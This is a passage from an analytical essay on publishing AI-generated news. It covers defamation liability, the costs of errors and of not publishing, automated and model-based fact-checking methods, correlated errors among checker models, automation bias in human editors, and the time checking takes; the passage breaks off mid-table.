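Courts elsewhere have given less weight to warnings. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI Overview that accused a publishing house of running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it made claims found in none of the pages it cited. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the sources. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition, according to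 PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, though it has announced an appeal.

In the Delaware case, the activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 false statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. His complaint says that Google's legal department had received two written warnings before the first of these statements appeared. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, partly because ignoring such warnings could be evidence of actual malice. A court has to accept the claimant's version of events at that stage, so the ruling is not a finding against Google. But it suggests that once someone has reported a false statement, a newsroom will find it much harder to defend continuing to publish the same kind of text unread.

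The law is unsettled. A month before the Delaware decision, Pope and Levine-Patton (2026) wrote in *When ChatGPT Lies* that early claims were struggling, often because of disclaimers or because claimants could not prove harm. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Wolf River's case went back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. These American and German cases all concern technology companies. News organisations are probably in a weaker position because, according to Lewis and co-authors, they cannot adopt the defences that Google and similar companies have used for algorithmic content.

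### What the publisher leaves out

Defamation law compensates only the person in the story, and only if that person finds the error, can afford a lawyer and wins or settles. Melton complained to the newspaper and then to the press complaints body, and neither did anything until she sued, by which point most people would have given up. The law does not compensate readers who avoided the restaurant or sold shares at the wrong moment because of the error.

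In the restaurant example, the full loss was $2,510, of which the site paid $10. If one such error in 1,000 leads to a $50,000 settlement, the site's average cost rises by $50 to $60. A site that counts only its own costs would refuse to spend $100 to prevent the error, although doing so would save the restaurant and its customers about $2,500. It will therefore tolerate far more errors than it would if it had to pay the full loss.

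A publisher that considers only the harm to itself will worry about the wrong errors, because that harm depends mainly on whether anyone notices the mistake. The missing mascots in the *Columbus Dispatch* harmed almost nobody, but they embarrassed Gannett so much that it stopped the program. A fluent paragraph that gives the wrong reason for a strike could mislead thousands of people without prompting a complaint. Generative models make this problem worse because their errors seldom look ridiculous.

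A newsroom can correct for this by writing down an estimate of the losses to readers and to the people in the story before considering its own. The estimates will be rough, but being off by a factor of two matters much less than leaving out 98% of the loss.

### What silence costs

Not publishing also has drawbacks, which are even easier to overlook because nobody requests a correction when a story is missing. The *Washington Post* used to cover about 15% of congressional races. In 2016 its software let it cover all 435 House races, 34 Senate races and 12 elections for governor. Ben Welsh, who led the data team at the *Los Angeles Times*, told Diakopoulos that automation there was not meant to save money but was "about doing stuff we couldn't otherwise do".

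The *Post*'s roughly 500 automated election articles drew more than 500,000 page views, or about 1,000 each. If advertising pays $5 per thousand views, each article earns about $5, and no newspaper would send a reporter to cover a safe seat for that. The article may be worth much more to the people who live there. Publishers therefore undercount the benefit, B, just as they undercount the loss. A publisher that counts only its own money will publish some harmful texts and leave some useful ones unwritten.

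The benefit also depends on what readers could find elsewhere. Everything in AP's earnings stories was already public, so their value came from reaching people who would not have read a press release. Making the shares easier to trade is a modest benefit. The Los Angeles County homicide notices were probably worth more per reader, because most of the deaths would otherwise have gone unreported.

Some texts lose most of their value while they wait for an editor. Diakopoulos judges that traders want instant headlines enough to accept some errors. An earthquake report helps people decide whether they or their relatives are in danger. If its value halves every ten minutes, it loses three-quarters of that value when an editor takes 20 minutes to approve it, and if the earthquake happens at three in the morning there may be no editor at all. A report on last month's house prices loses almost nothing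 by waiting until the afternoon. Any value lost to waiting belongs in the checking cost, c, alongside the editor's time.

The texts that lose the most value when delayed are often the ones that do the most harm when they are wrong. People act on them immediately, so speed is valuable, but a correction comes too late, as it did for anyone who sold United's shares at $3. Urgency therefore justifies skipping the check only when the source is reliable enough, or a false alarm harmless enough, that readers would rather have the report now and accept an occasional mistake.

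## Checking generated text by machine

Software can check some texts in a fraction of a second, so an urgent story need not wait 20 minutes for an editor. But a program can check a claim only if it has a source to compare it with. A text is verifiable to the extent that a person or a program can easily and reliably compare its claims with a source that establishes whether they are true.

If a generative model writes a story about a bakery chain's quarterly results, four of its claims might need very different checks.

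| Claim | What settles it | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| The company earned $12 million | A row in the data feed | A program compares two numbers |
| It blamed the price of butter for weak sales | The press release the newsroom gave the model | A person or a model finds the passage and judges whether it means the same |
| This was its best quarter since 2019 | The open record, such as old company reports | Someone has to find the right reports first |
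| Staff in Leeds expect their branch to close | Nothing written down yet | A reporter phones the staff |

Checking the profit takes almost no work, while checking the branch in Leeds takes perhaps an afternoon of phone calls. The harder checks are also less reliable. Two numbers either match or differ, but editors could disagree about whether a press release that mentions "higher ingredient costs" blames butter. Someone who searches old reports and finds no better quarter may have missed one. A program that searches the open record can also find the wrong source or none, which is how the chatbots made most of their errors in the February 2026 test.

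A newsroom can make generated text easier to check by confining the model to facts in a data feed or in documents the newsroom supplies, and by changing how the model writes.

### Leaving the values to software

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate text about data without having the model write the data's values itself. The model receives the data with a name for each value. It writes its text as usual but puts the name wherever the value belongs. An ordinary program then replaces each name with its value.

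For a basketball game, the model might write "VISITOR-CITY beat HOME-CITY by VISITOR-POINTS to HOME-POINTS", which the program turns into "Portland beat Denver by 110 to 109". The model can also write a calculation, such as adding the points from two quarters to get the half-time score, and leave the arithmetic to the program. The model's text resembles one of Quakebot's templates, but the model writes a new one for each game from that game's data.

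In a test on 20 basketball games, GPT-4 named the right field for 99.5% of the values. A simpler method searches the finished text for each value in the data and assumes that any match refers to that field. Only 35% to 46% of its links were right, presumably because a number like 12 can appear in many places in a basketball table. Finding a story's number somewhere in the data is therefore weak evidence that the story uses it correctly.

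Even if 99.5% of references are correct, a summary with 30 values has about a 13% chance of including at least one wrong reference, assuming the mistakes are independent. Some wrong references do no harm, because the wrong field can hold the same value as the right one. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Sometimes the model names a field that does not exist, and the program prints "undefined". In the worst test, 4% of the texts contained such a gap. A newsroom can easily block these texts, as Gannett could have blocked the stories with missing mascots.

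The references also help people check more quickly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to judge whether summaries of games matched the statistics, after changing a value slightly in some of them. Half of the summaries let the reader hover over a number to see where it came from. People took 20% less time over these and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no better at finding the errors, so the extra confidence is a slight worry. In the publishing decision, the links lowered the checking cost, c, and left the catch rate, d, unchanged.

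This method does not check the words around the values. In "Portland crushed Denver by 110 to 109", the numbers are correct, but "crushed" is wrong for a one-point win. The model could also add that a player had just recovered from an injury, without using any field in the data. A program can reject every text that has a digit outside the placeholders, but no rule that simple would catch "crushed". If the feed is wrong, the program will insert the wrong value.

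### Letting a model write the rules

A newsroom could instead use the model only once, to write a template system. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, gave this job to a team of AI agents, which worked as follows:

1. One agent writes test cases, with at least three for every type of fact in the data.
2. Another designs the program, and a third writes it function by function.
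3. The program runs on the test cases, and a model judges whether each text states all the facts and nothing else.
4. If texts fail, another agent decides whether to repair some functions or start again with a new design.

The cycle ends when every test passes or after a set number of rounds. Given Chopin's birthplace and year of birth, the finished program should write something like "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." The program no longer uses a language model, so it is as fast as any other template system. It wrote the texts for a whole test set in seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while the language model Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds on a graphics chip.

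Six specialists read 100 texts from a program that GPT-4.1 agents had written and 100 that Llama 3.3 had written directly from the facts. They found no hallucinations in the program's texts, but 5% of Llama's had a major hallucination and 7% a minor one. Each system left out a fact in 6% of its texts. Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts only shows that the rate is probably below 3%, and a model that judged the full test set flagged unsupported facts in 2.9% of the program's texts.

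The gap was wider on a test set in which researchers had swapped names to make the facts false, contradicting what a model might have learned. The judge found unsupported additions in 21% of Llama's texts, compared with 7% of the program's. The program follows fixed rules and has no learned facts, so it cannot replace a pope named in the data with one it saw in training.

People also have a realistic chance of understanding such a program before they approve it. The programs averaged 168 lines. Two software engineers took an average of 9.6 seconds to find the line of code that had produced a highlighted word in each of 25 texts. They repaired nearly every omission within five minutes.

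Some systems of this kind are less readable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes an earlier version that scored better on text quality than the same model writing directly. But according to Lango and Dušek, it needed more than 113,000 rules for data that the newer method covers with 16 programs totalling roughly 2,700 lines. Nobody could meaningfully approve that many rules. An editor who cannot read code would have to approve the 16 programs by reading sample texts, much as AP's journalists did with Wordsmith.

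The approved program has the weaknesses of any template system. Some of the programs crashed when a new data set used a different date format, which is fairly harmless because a crashed program publishes nothing. A stock split would be worse, because an agent that did not anticipate one would write neither a rule nor a test for it, and the program could publish an error. AP and its competitors have already learned about many such cases from their own mistakes, and a newsroom could give the agents a list of them at the start.

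### Matching every number before display

A newsroom can let the model write freely and check each number afterwards. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal by a World Bank researcher, describes a system that first retrieves the relevant records from a database. Each record has an identifier, a measure, a country or company, a date, a value and a unit. The model must attach a record's identifier to every number it writes, and a program compares the number with that record. If they match, the reader sees a verification mark next to the number. Numbers that don't match or have no identifier get no mark.

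The newsroom has to decide what counts as a match between a generated figure and its source. The World Bank put the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 5.7%. If the model writes 6%, that figure fails an exact comparison but passes one that allows rounding to whole numbers. Another rule could accept "about 6%" but not a plain "6%".

Solatorio's rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so when rounding to whole numbers it would accept 6.4% in the text for a source figure of 5.7%, because both round to 6. A newspaper should round only the source's figure and require the text to match the result exactly.

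Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a record under the chosen rule. No test of a model can give as strong a guarantee. But the method leaves unmarked numbers on the page, which may suit a chatbot better than a newspaper, since few readers would notice a missing mark. A newsroom that publishes without a human check should hold any story that contains an unmarked number.

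The guarantee also covers only the number, and a correct number can be part of a false sentence. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 190 of AI agents' wrong answers to questions about companies' finances. One agent correctly calculated that 43.3% of Apple's lease payments were due after more than five years, but called this the majority. Another calculated that Citibank's pension expense would change by −27 + 21 = −6 million dollars, but reported an increase of $6 million. A third looked up Walmart's income in the wrong table and reported that its income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%.

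Only two of the 190 answers went wrong mainly because of an arithmetic or sign error, so repeating the calculations would have caught very little. In 76%, the main fault was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. A language model sorted the answers by main fault and nobody checked its work, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

Guan and colleagues' own checker is meant to check more of the sentence. A model records the company, period and unit behind each number, along with a quotation from the source. Fixed rules then test whether these fit the question. The checker accepts the answer, rejects it, or abstains if the evidence is insufficient. A newsroom could publish the answers the checker accepts and send those on which it abstains to an editor.

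How well the checker worked depended heavily on the evidence it had. When it could use figures that companies had filed with the American regulator in a standard format, 99.8% of the answers it accepted were right. On the harder questions that had produced the 190 errors, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. When the checker had only a passage and a table, its advantage over the judge was small. The questions also differed, but the pattern is what we would expect from the scale of verifiability.

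A formula can be an even better check where one applies. The system in *FormaFin* (2026) turns conditions in loan agreements into formulas and compares other models' answers with the results. It caught 98.0% to 99.7% of the errors made by open models and 95.6% of those made by a stronger commercial model. One model answered only 24% of the questions correctly, yet 99% of the answers that the system accepted from it were right. So a reliable check can make even a poor model usable, although the newsroom would have to throw away most of this one's output. The system also wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers, and it flags every question for which it has no working formula.

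### Linking each sentence to its source

Most news does not come in tables. For a summary of a report or a speech, the nearest equivalent to number matching is to link each sentence to the passage that supports it. The model writes a sentence and copies the supporting words from the document. A program searches the document for exactly those words and holds the sentence back from publication if it cannot find them. If it finds them, a person or another model judges whether they support the sentence.

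Direct quotations are the easiest text to check because they should match the source word for word. Searching the BBC article would have exposed Perplexity's altered quotation from the union leader in Birmingham. The same method would have stopped the *New York Times* from quoting Pierre Poilievre on "turncoats" if someone had given the checking program his speech.

Quotations are a good place to start, because journalists at a Cleveland newsroom that uses AI to turn reporters' material into articles told the Columbia Journalism Review that the AI was most likely to get quotations wrong. A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, which takes very little computing. The search has to allow for different quotation marks and for cuts, and it cannot work on translated quotations.

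Less is known about checking sentences that paraphrase. Guan and colleagues' checker discards any supporting quotation that does not appear in the evidence or lacks the relevant number, and then cannot accept the claim. This prevents the model from inventing evidence, but not from attaching a real passage to the wrong year. NotebookLM also cites passages, but it still hallucinated in some of its answers about TikTok.

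An exact match can also support a false sentence. A search would have found the remark that ChatGPT credited to President Zelensky, because only the speaker was wrong. It would also find the source passage for a senator's opinion that was reported as fact. Omissions are even harder to catch. Suppose a council report says that engineers found a bridge safe in March and closed it in June. A summary that mentions only March could link every sentence to its source and still leave readers thinking the bridge is open. To catch that, the checker would have to read the document for what the summary left out.

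### A second model as checker

Judging a paraphrase takes some understanding of language, so newsrooms have begun to give the job to a second model. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day. For each one, a model suggests a headline and search terms, among other things, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. The system belongs to VG's owner, Schibsted. Across all the newsrooms that use it, the second model rejected about one in six first attempts in October 2026, according to Trattner.

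One in six is neither an error rate nor a catch rate. The checker rejects some bad texts and some good ones, so its rejection rate is

rejection rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the error rate, d is the catch rate and f is the share of good texts that the checker rejects by mistake. Very different combinations produce one in six.

| Error rate, p | Catch rate, d | Good texts rejected, f | Rejection rate | Errors among accepted texts |
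|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% | 16% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 50% | 2.4% | 17% | 18% |

The systems in the top and bottom rows have the same rejection rate, but the top one is perfect and the bottom one lets through so many errors that nobody should publish its texts unread. The real p may also be lower than the rejection rate suggests, because a text can be rejected for a fault that isn't a material error, such as a headline that is too long or a search term that is useless.

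Schibsted could estimate p, the share of attempts that contain a material error, and d, the share of those the model catches, by having people read a sample of both the rejected and the accepted attempts. Suppose the model rejects 167 of 1,000 attempts, and 30% of the rejected attempts and 2% of the accepted ones contain a material error. The model has then caught 50 errors and missed about 17, so p is 6.7% and d is 75%. The calculation needs the accepted attempts, though a newsroom may be tempted to read only the rejected ones because they contain the interesting failures.

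Large values of f are common. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, gave models sets of company accounts, some consistent and some with one altered figure. Nine of 14 model runs flagged 95% to 100% of the consistent accounts as faulty. Such a model would look strict to a newsroom, but its verdicts would contain almost no information. The best run flagged none of the consistent accounts and caught every error when it saw unrounded figures, but it caught 79% when the figures were realistically rounded. Newspapers round nearly every large number they print, so a test on exact figures may overstate the catch rate.

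*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) measures how many errors a model finds in news text from Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper publisher. The researchers first sorted the errors in 234 published corrections, where names were the largest group and others included "sales" for "operating profit" and "2 tons" for "20,000 tons". They then planted similar errors in 1,100 texts from the newspaper's archive and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words, without giving it any sources.

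On errors planted by a program, GPT-5.4 found 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong. It did much worse on 147 real errors that Nikkei had published and corrected. The harmonic mean of the two percentages fell from 52% to 17%, so at least one of them must have been 17% or lower on the real errors. Those errors had already got past the newspaper's editors, so they were probably harder to spot than the planted ones.

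These results measure how well GPT-5.4 catches human errors, and the rate for generated text may differ. Some of the errors came from typing Japanese characters, which a generative model seldom gets wrong in the same way. The model's lack of sources matters more than this difference. It did best on errors that contradicted the rest of the article and much worse on the majority, which required outside knowledge. It also did fairly well on wrong units, where common sense often helps, as with a claim that the heaviest person ever weighed 635 grams. But a model that has only the article can do little about a wrong name, so a newsroom should give its checker the same source material as the writer.

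### When two checks miss the same errors

A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose 500 of a newsroom's 10,000 generated stories contain a material error. One checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 0.5% of the errors, and two or three bad stories would reach readers.

But the second checker may miss exactly the stories that the first one missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

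share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With m₁ = 10% and m₂ = 5%, the square root is about 0.065. The table applies the formula to the 500 bad stories.

| How the misses overlap | Errors both miss | Bad stories published |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, ρ = 0 | 0.5% | 2 or 3 |
| ρ = 0.26 | 2.2% | 11 |
| ρ = 0.36 | 2.9% | 14 |
| As much as possible | 5% | 25 |

The better checker would let through 25 bad stories on its own, so the other checker adds nothing in the last case. The middle values come from an experiment with 15 open models, in which simple classifiers read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

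In the experiment, choosing a checker from another company made almost no difference, although it should have helped a little. With one type of classifier, both models in a same-family pair accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related. An outlet such as Redazione Zero, which uses models from different companies, should not assume that a claim is true because the models agree. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot come from three companies, yet all of them named Francis as pope after his death.

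Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, which is also what a checker has to decide about a story and its source. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth

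9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent ones. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member alone 71.8%, so a newsroom would have paid for nine judges to get roughly the accuracy of one. The panel might do better on plain facts, since some of the items were ambiguous enough to divide human readers too.

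As models improve, their errors may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This happened more often with more accurate models. Such models still make fewer errors overall, but a second model is less likely to catch the errors that remain.

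One test for shared blind spots needs no source. Gorbett and colleagues ask each checker about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two checkers both accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true statement. The test exposes those six shared errors. It misses the other four, where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

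A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. A program that compares digits is unaffected by how plausible a number sounds, so it will catch a wrong profit figure that two language models might both accept. A model may catch text that calls 43.3% a majority, which the program would miss. Both checks can still fail if they rely on the same faulty feed.

A newsroom can measure how often two checks miss the same errors instead of multiplying their miss rates. It could plant 300 realistic errors, such as swapped speakers and figures from the wrong year, and count how many get past both checks. If one check misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, the newsroom should expect one or two to get past both when the misses are unrelated, and 15 when they overlap completely. The Nikkei results suggest that real errors will be harder to catch than planted ones, so it should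 include errors from its own past corrections.

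## Checking generated text by people

Human editors miss errors in generated text too. In January 2023 CNET, an American technology site, acknowledged that it had used AI to help write 77 articles explaining personal finance. CNET told readers that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" them, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). After Futurism, a rival site, found mistakes, CNET audited the whole series. It corrected 41 of the 77 articles, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

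The best-known mistake was in an article called "What Is Compound Interest?". It suggested that someone who deposits $10,000 at 3% interest, compounding annually, would earn $10,300 in a year. The account would hold 10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300, but $10,000 of that is the original deposit, so the saver earns only $300. The article's figure was about 34 times the true earnings. A program that only repeated the multiplication would have missed the mistake, which was in the word "earn". An editor could have caught it just by asking whether a savings account can double someone's money in a year.

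Another mistake was harder to spot because an editor needs a calculator or some knowledge of loans to catch it. The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors* describes an article that put the interest on a $25,000 car loan at $1,000, which is 4% of the loan. Borrowers usually repay monthly and owe interest only on the remaining balance. On a five-year loan, they would pay about $920 in interest in the first year, less in each later year, and about $2,600 in total.

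CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that only a small number of the articles needed substantial correction. The minor problems included incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. Some corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". A transposed number in an article about interest rates could mislead a reader as badly as the $10,300 did, but vague language is only a fault of style. Because some corrections fixed only faults of this kind, the share of articles with a material error was probably below 53%, but CNET did not publish a breakdown.

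We can't work out the editors' catch rate, d, from the corrections either. Perhaps 80% of the drafts contained an error and the editors fully corrected a third of those, or perhaps 53% did and the editors fully corrected none. The editors may also have introduced some of the errors, since they wrote the outlines and added to the drafts. But CNET's staff found many of the errors once they looked, so most were probably not too hard for an editor to catch. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wondered whether the "seemingly authoritative AI voice" had led the editors to lower their guard.

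### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

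Other studies have found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks like those in their jobs. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to. The radiologists are an exception, though presumably they knew that no patient depended on their ratings.

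Whether editors have to fix the errors they find also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. An editor who must rewrite every faulty paragraph has a similar reason to overlook errors, so a newsroom might do better to let editors reject a text with one click and have somebody else repair it. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

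Even professional journalists can miss errors in generated text. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists used AI to turn articles into short news videos. Just before filming, six major and eight minor errors remained, of which the AI had introduced four major and five minor. In one script a character offered to "start training my own railings". An editor asked whether this was a local expression, and the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Many of the errors were stylistic, such as empty dialogue, and the study gives no count of the errors the journalists removed.

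### How many errors people catch

The best catch rates come from medicine, where a person reviews notes that software drafts from what doctors and patients say. This is fairly close to checking a summary against an article.

The review *For the record* reports one of the most encouraging results. When people checked notes produced by speech recognition, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. However, speech recognition tends to produce words that make no sense in context, so its errors are probably easier to spot than a generative model's.

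People are worse at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, and the paper treats even this figure as optimistic. In another study it cites, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a careful reader could detect from the report alone. They found 62% on average, with individual results ranging from 42% to 92%. If editors vary as much, the share of omissions a newsroom catches depends heavily on who is working that day.

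Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the text points to them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal documents, explains that a lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

People and programs can also produce different error counts. In another study that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same set. If the program was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, and if the clinicians were right, about three-quarters of the program's flags were false alarms. The researchers seem wise to have published both figures without choosing between them.

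For news, the closest thing to a measure of how well people check generated text is a count of the errors that reached readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared 100 published articles that a detector had classified as AI-generated with 100 that it had classified as human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Some editors may have checked their articles carefully and others not at all, so the 41% is neither the error rate before checking nor a measure of how many errors any editor caught. It does suggest that a good deal of generated text is published without an effective check.

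### Rare errors and busy editors

A catch rate measured on one set of texts may not hold for another, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people labelling items for AI training. In one experiment, only 10% of the items were of the kind people were looking for, and they missed more than half of those.

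Editing differs from labelling, but the effect could be worse in newsrooms, which hope for error rates well below 10%. Suppose an editor spends two minutes on each of 1,000 texts. The example below uses invented catch rates that fall as errors become rarer.

| Error rate, p | Catch rate, d | Errors caught | Errors published | Editor's time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 25 minutes |
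| 1% | 40% | 4 | 6 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The better model still leads to fewer published errors, but the editor now works for a whole day to catch one. Even with a catch rate of 80%, catching one would take more than four hours.

Adding readers helps only if the newsroom combines their judgements sensibly. In the labelling study, pooling several people's answers usually reduced the misses, but not in the experiment where individuals missed more than half. The cause is majority voting. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors, the majority will miss 65%. A newsroom should therefore hold a text when any one reader objects. The three would then miss only 22% of errors (0.6³), or rather more if they tend to overlook the same things.

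Planting errors in generated text can test automated checks, and it would also make errors less rare for an editor. Someone would have to make sure the planted errors never reached readers.

People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that they checked AI output less when they were short of time or when little seemed to be at stake. One had become careless until an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Healthcare professionals surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. People probably overstate how much they check, so the true figure may be lower. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more.

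A long run of good texts can weaken the check on the next one, even when the reviewer isn't lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested an AI reviewer, not people, on short briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafts had only a tenth of their actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Skipping those checks would have been reasonable if the stated rate had been correct. An editor who relies on last year's error rate, or on a supplier's flattering one, could make the same mistake.

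Lijo also cites an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants who used the AI finished sooner than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

### Seconds for the author, minutes for a stranger

The time a check takes varies as much as the share of errors it catches. The most useful figures for a newsroom are estimates that Jan Stian Vold, development editor at Bergens Tidende, gave to Trattner, but nobody has timed the work.

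| Task at Bergens Tidende | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A reporter writes a short version of their own story | 3 to 5 minutes |
| The reporter checks an AI-written short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| An editor checks it too | Another 1 to 2 minutes |

On these figures, the reporter saves between one minute and almost five per story. Over a day's 15 to 20 stories, the newsroom saves between 15 minutes and about 1 hour 40 minutes. This assumes that an editor would also have read a short version written by hand. If not, the two checks could take four minutes, which is longer than the three minutes of writing they replace.

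Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, which means one or two a day. Checking each text takes one to four minutes, so the newspaper spends 10 to 40 minutes of staff time for each fix. Most fixes concern style, so the rate of material errors is presumably far below 10%. Vold described hallucinations as "almost never" a problem. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way, but newspapers corrected only about 2% of the faulty stories in Maier's survey, so the lack of known mistakes is weak evidence.

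Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, which owns the newspaper, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general and Vold about summaries of finished articles, so both may be right.

A reporter checks so quickly because most of the work is finding out what is true, which the reporter has already done. Only comparing the text with the facts remains. Suppose a council votes 7–4 to close a library and the summary gives the vote as 7–5. The reporter who sat through the meeting sees the mistake at once, while a stranger has to look up the vote in the article or the minutes. The reporter is also more likely to notice an omission, because the only sure way to find one is to redo the research, and it is still fresh in the reporter's mind.

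The reporter's knowledge doesn't help catch errors the reporter made. If the real vote was 8–3 and the reporter misheard it as 7–4, the summary will repeat the article's number and the reporter will approve it. Having an editor check the summary takes an extra minute or two and gives someone else a chance to question the number, but an editor who compares the summary only with the article will approve it too.

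Elsewhere, checking is slower. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient, so each reply still took more than four minutes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) found that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave doctors more to edit, which may be one reason replies still took that long.

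Office workers report larger losses. In one survey that Trattner cites, employees spent nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them on rework. In another, they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but was not. These figures are self-reported and mostly concern longer documents. The checker often first had to work out what a right answer would look like.

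OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses tasks from many professions, shows how much of the time saved by using a model can be lost to checking. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert reviews GPT-5's output and redoes whatever fails, the work is only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, according to Lijo. A task that takes an expert 90 minutes would then take 65 to 80. Newer models fail less often, but even if GPT-5 had never failed, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times, or 25 minutes for the same task.

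Short texts are quicker to check, but errors still get into them. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite the safeguards.

### How much checking fits into nine minutes

The Quartz reporter who published at least 52 AI-assisted articles in a day had roughly nine minutes for each. Waugh puts the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day, or 385 words per article. Reading them once at 240 words a minute takes 83 minutes, or about a minute and a half per article, which leaves less than eight minutes to choose a subject, find a source, and generate, edit and check the text. The articles are mostly rewrites of other outlets' work, so the reporter has to check them without having done the original reporting.

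Lijo offers a way to estimate what a few minutes can achieve, borrowed from the theory of searching for lost objects. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, the value in Lijo's example, the catch rate rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Minutes spent checking | Catch rate, d |
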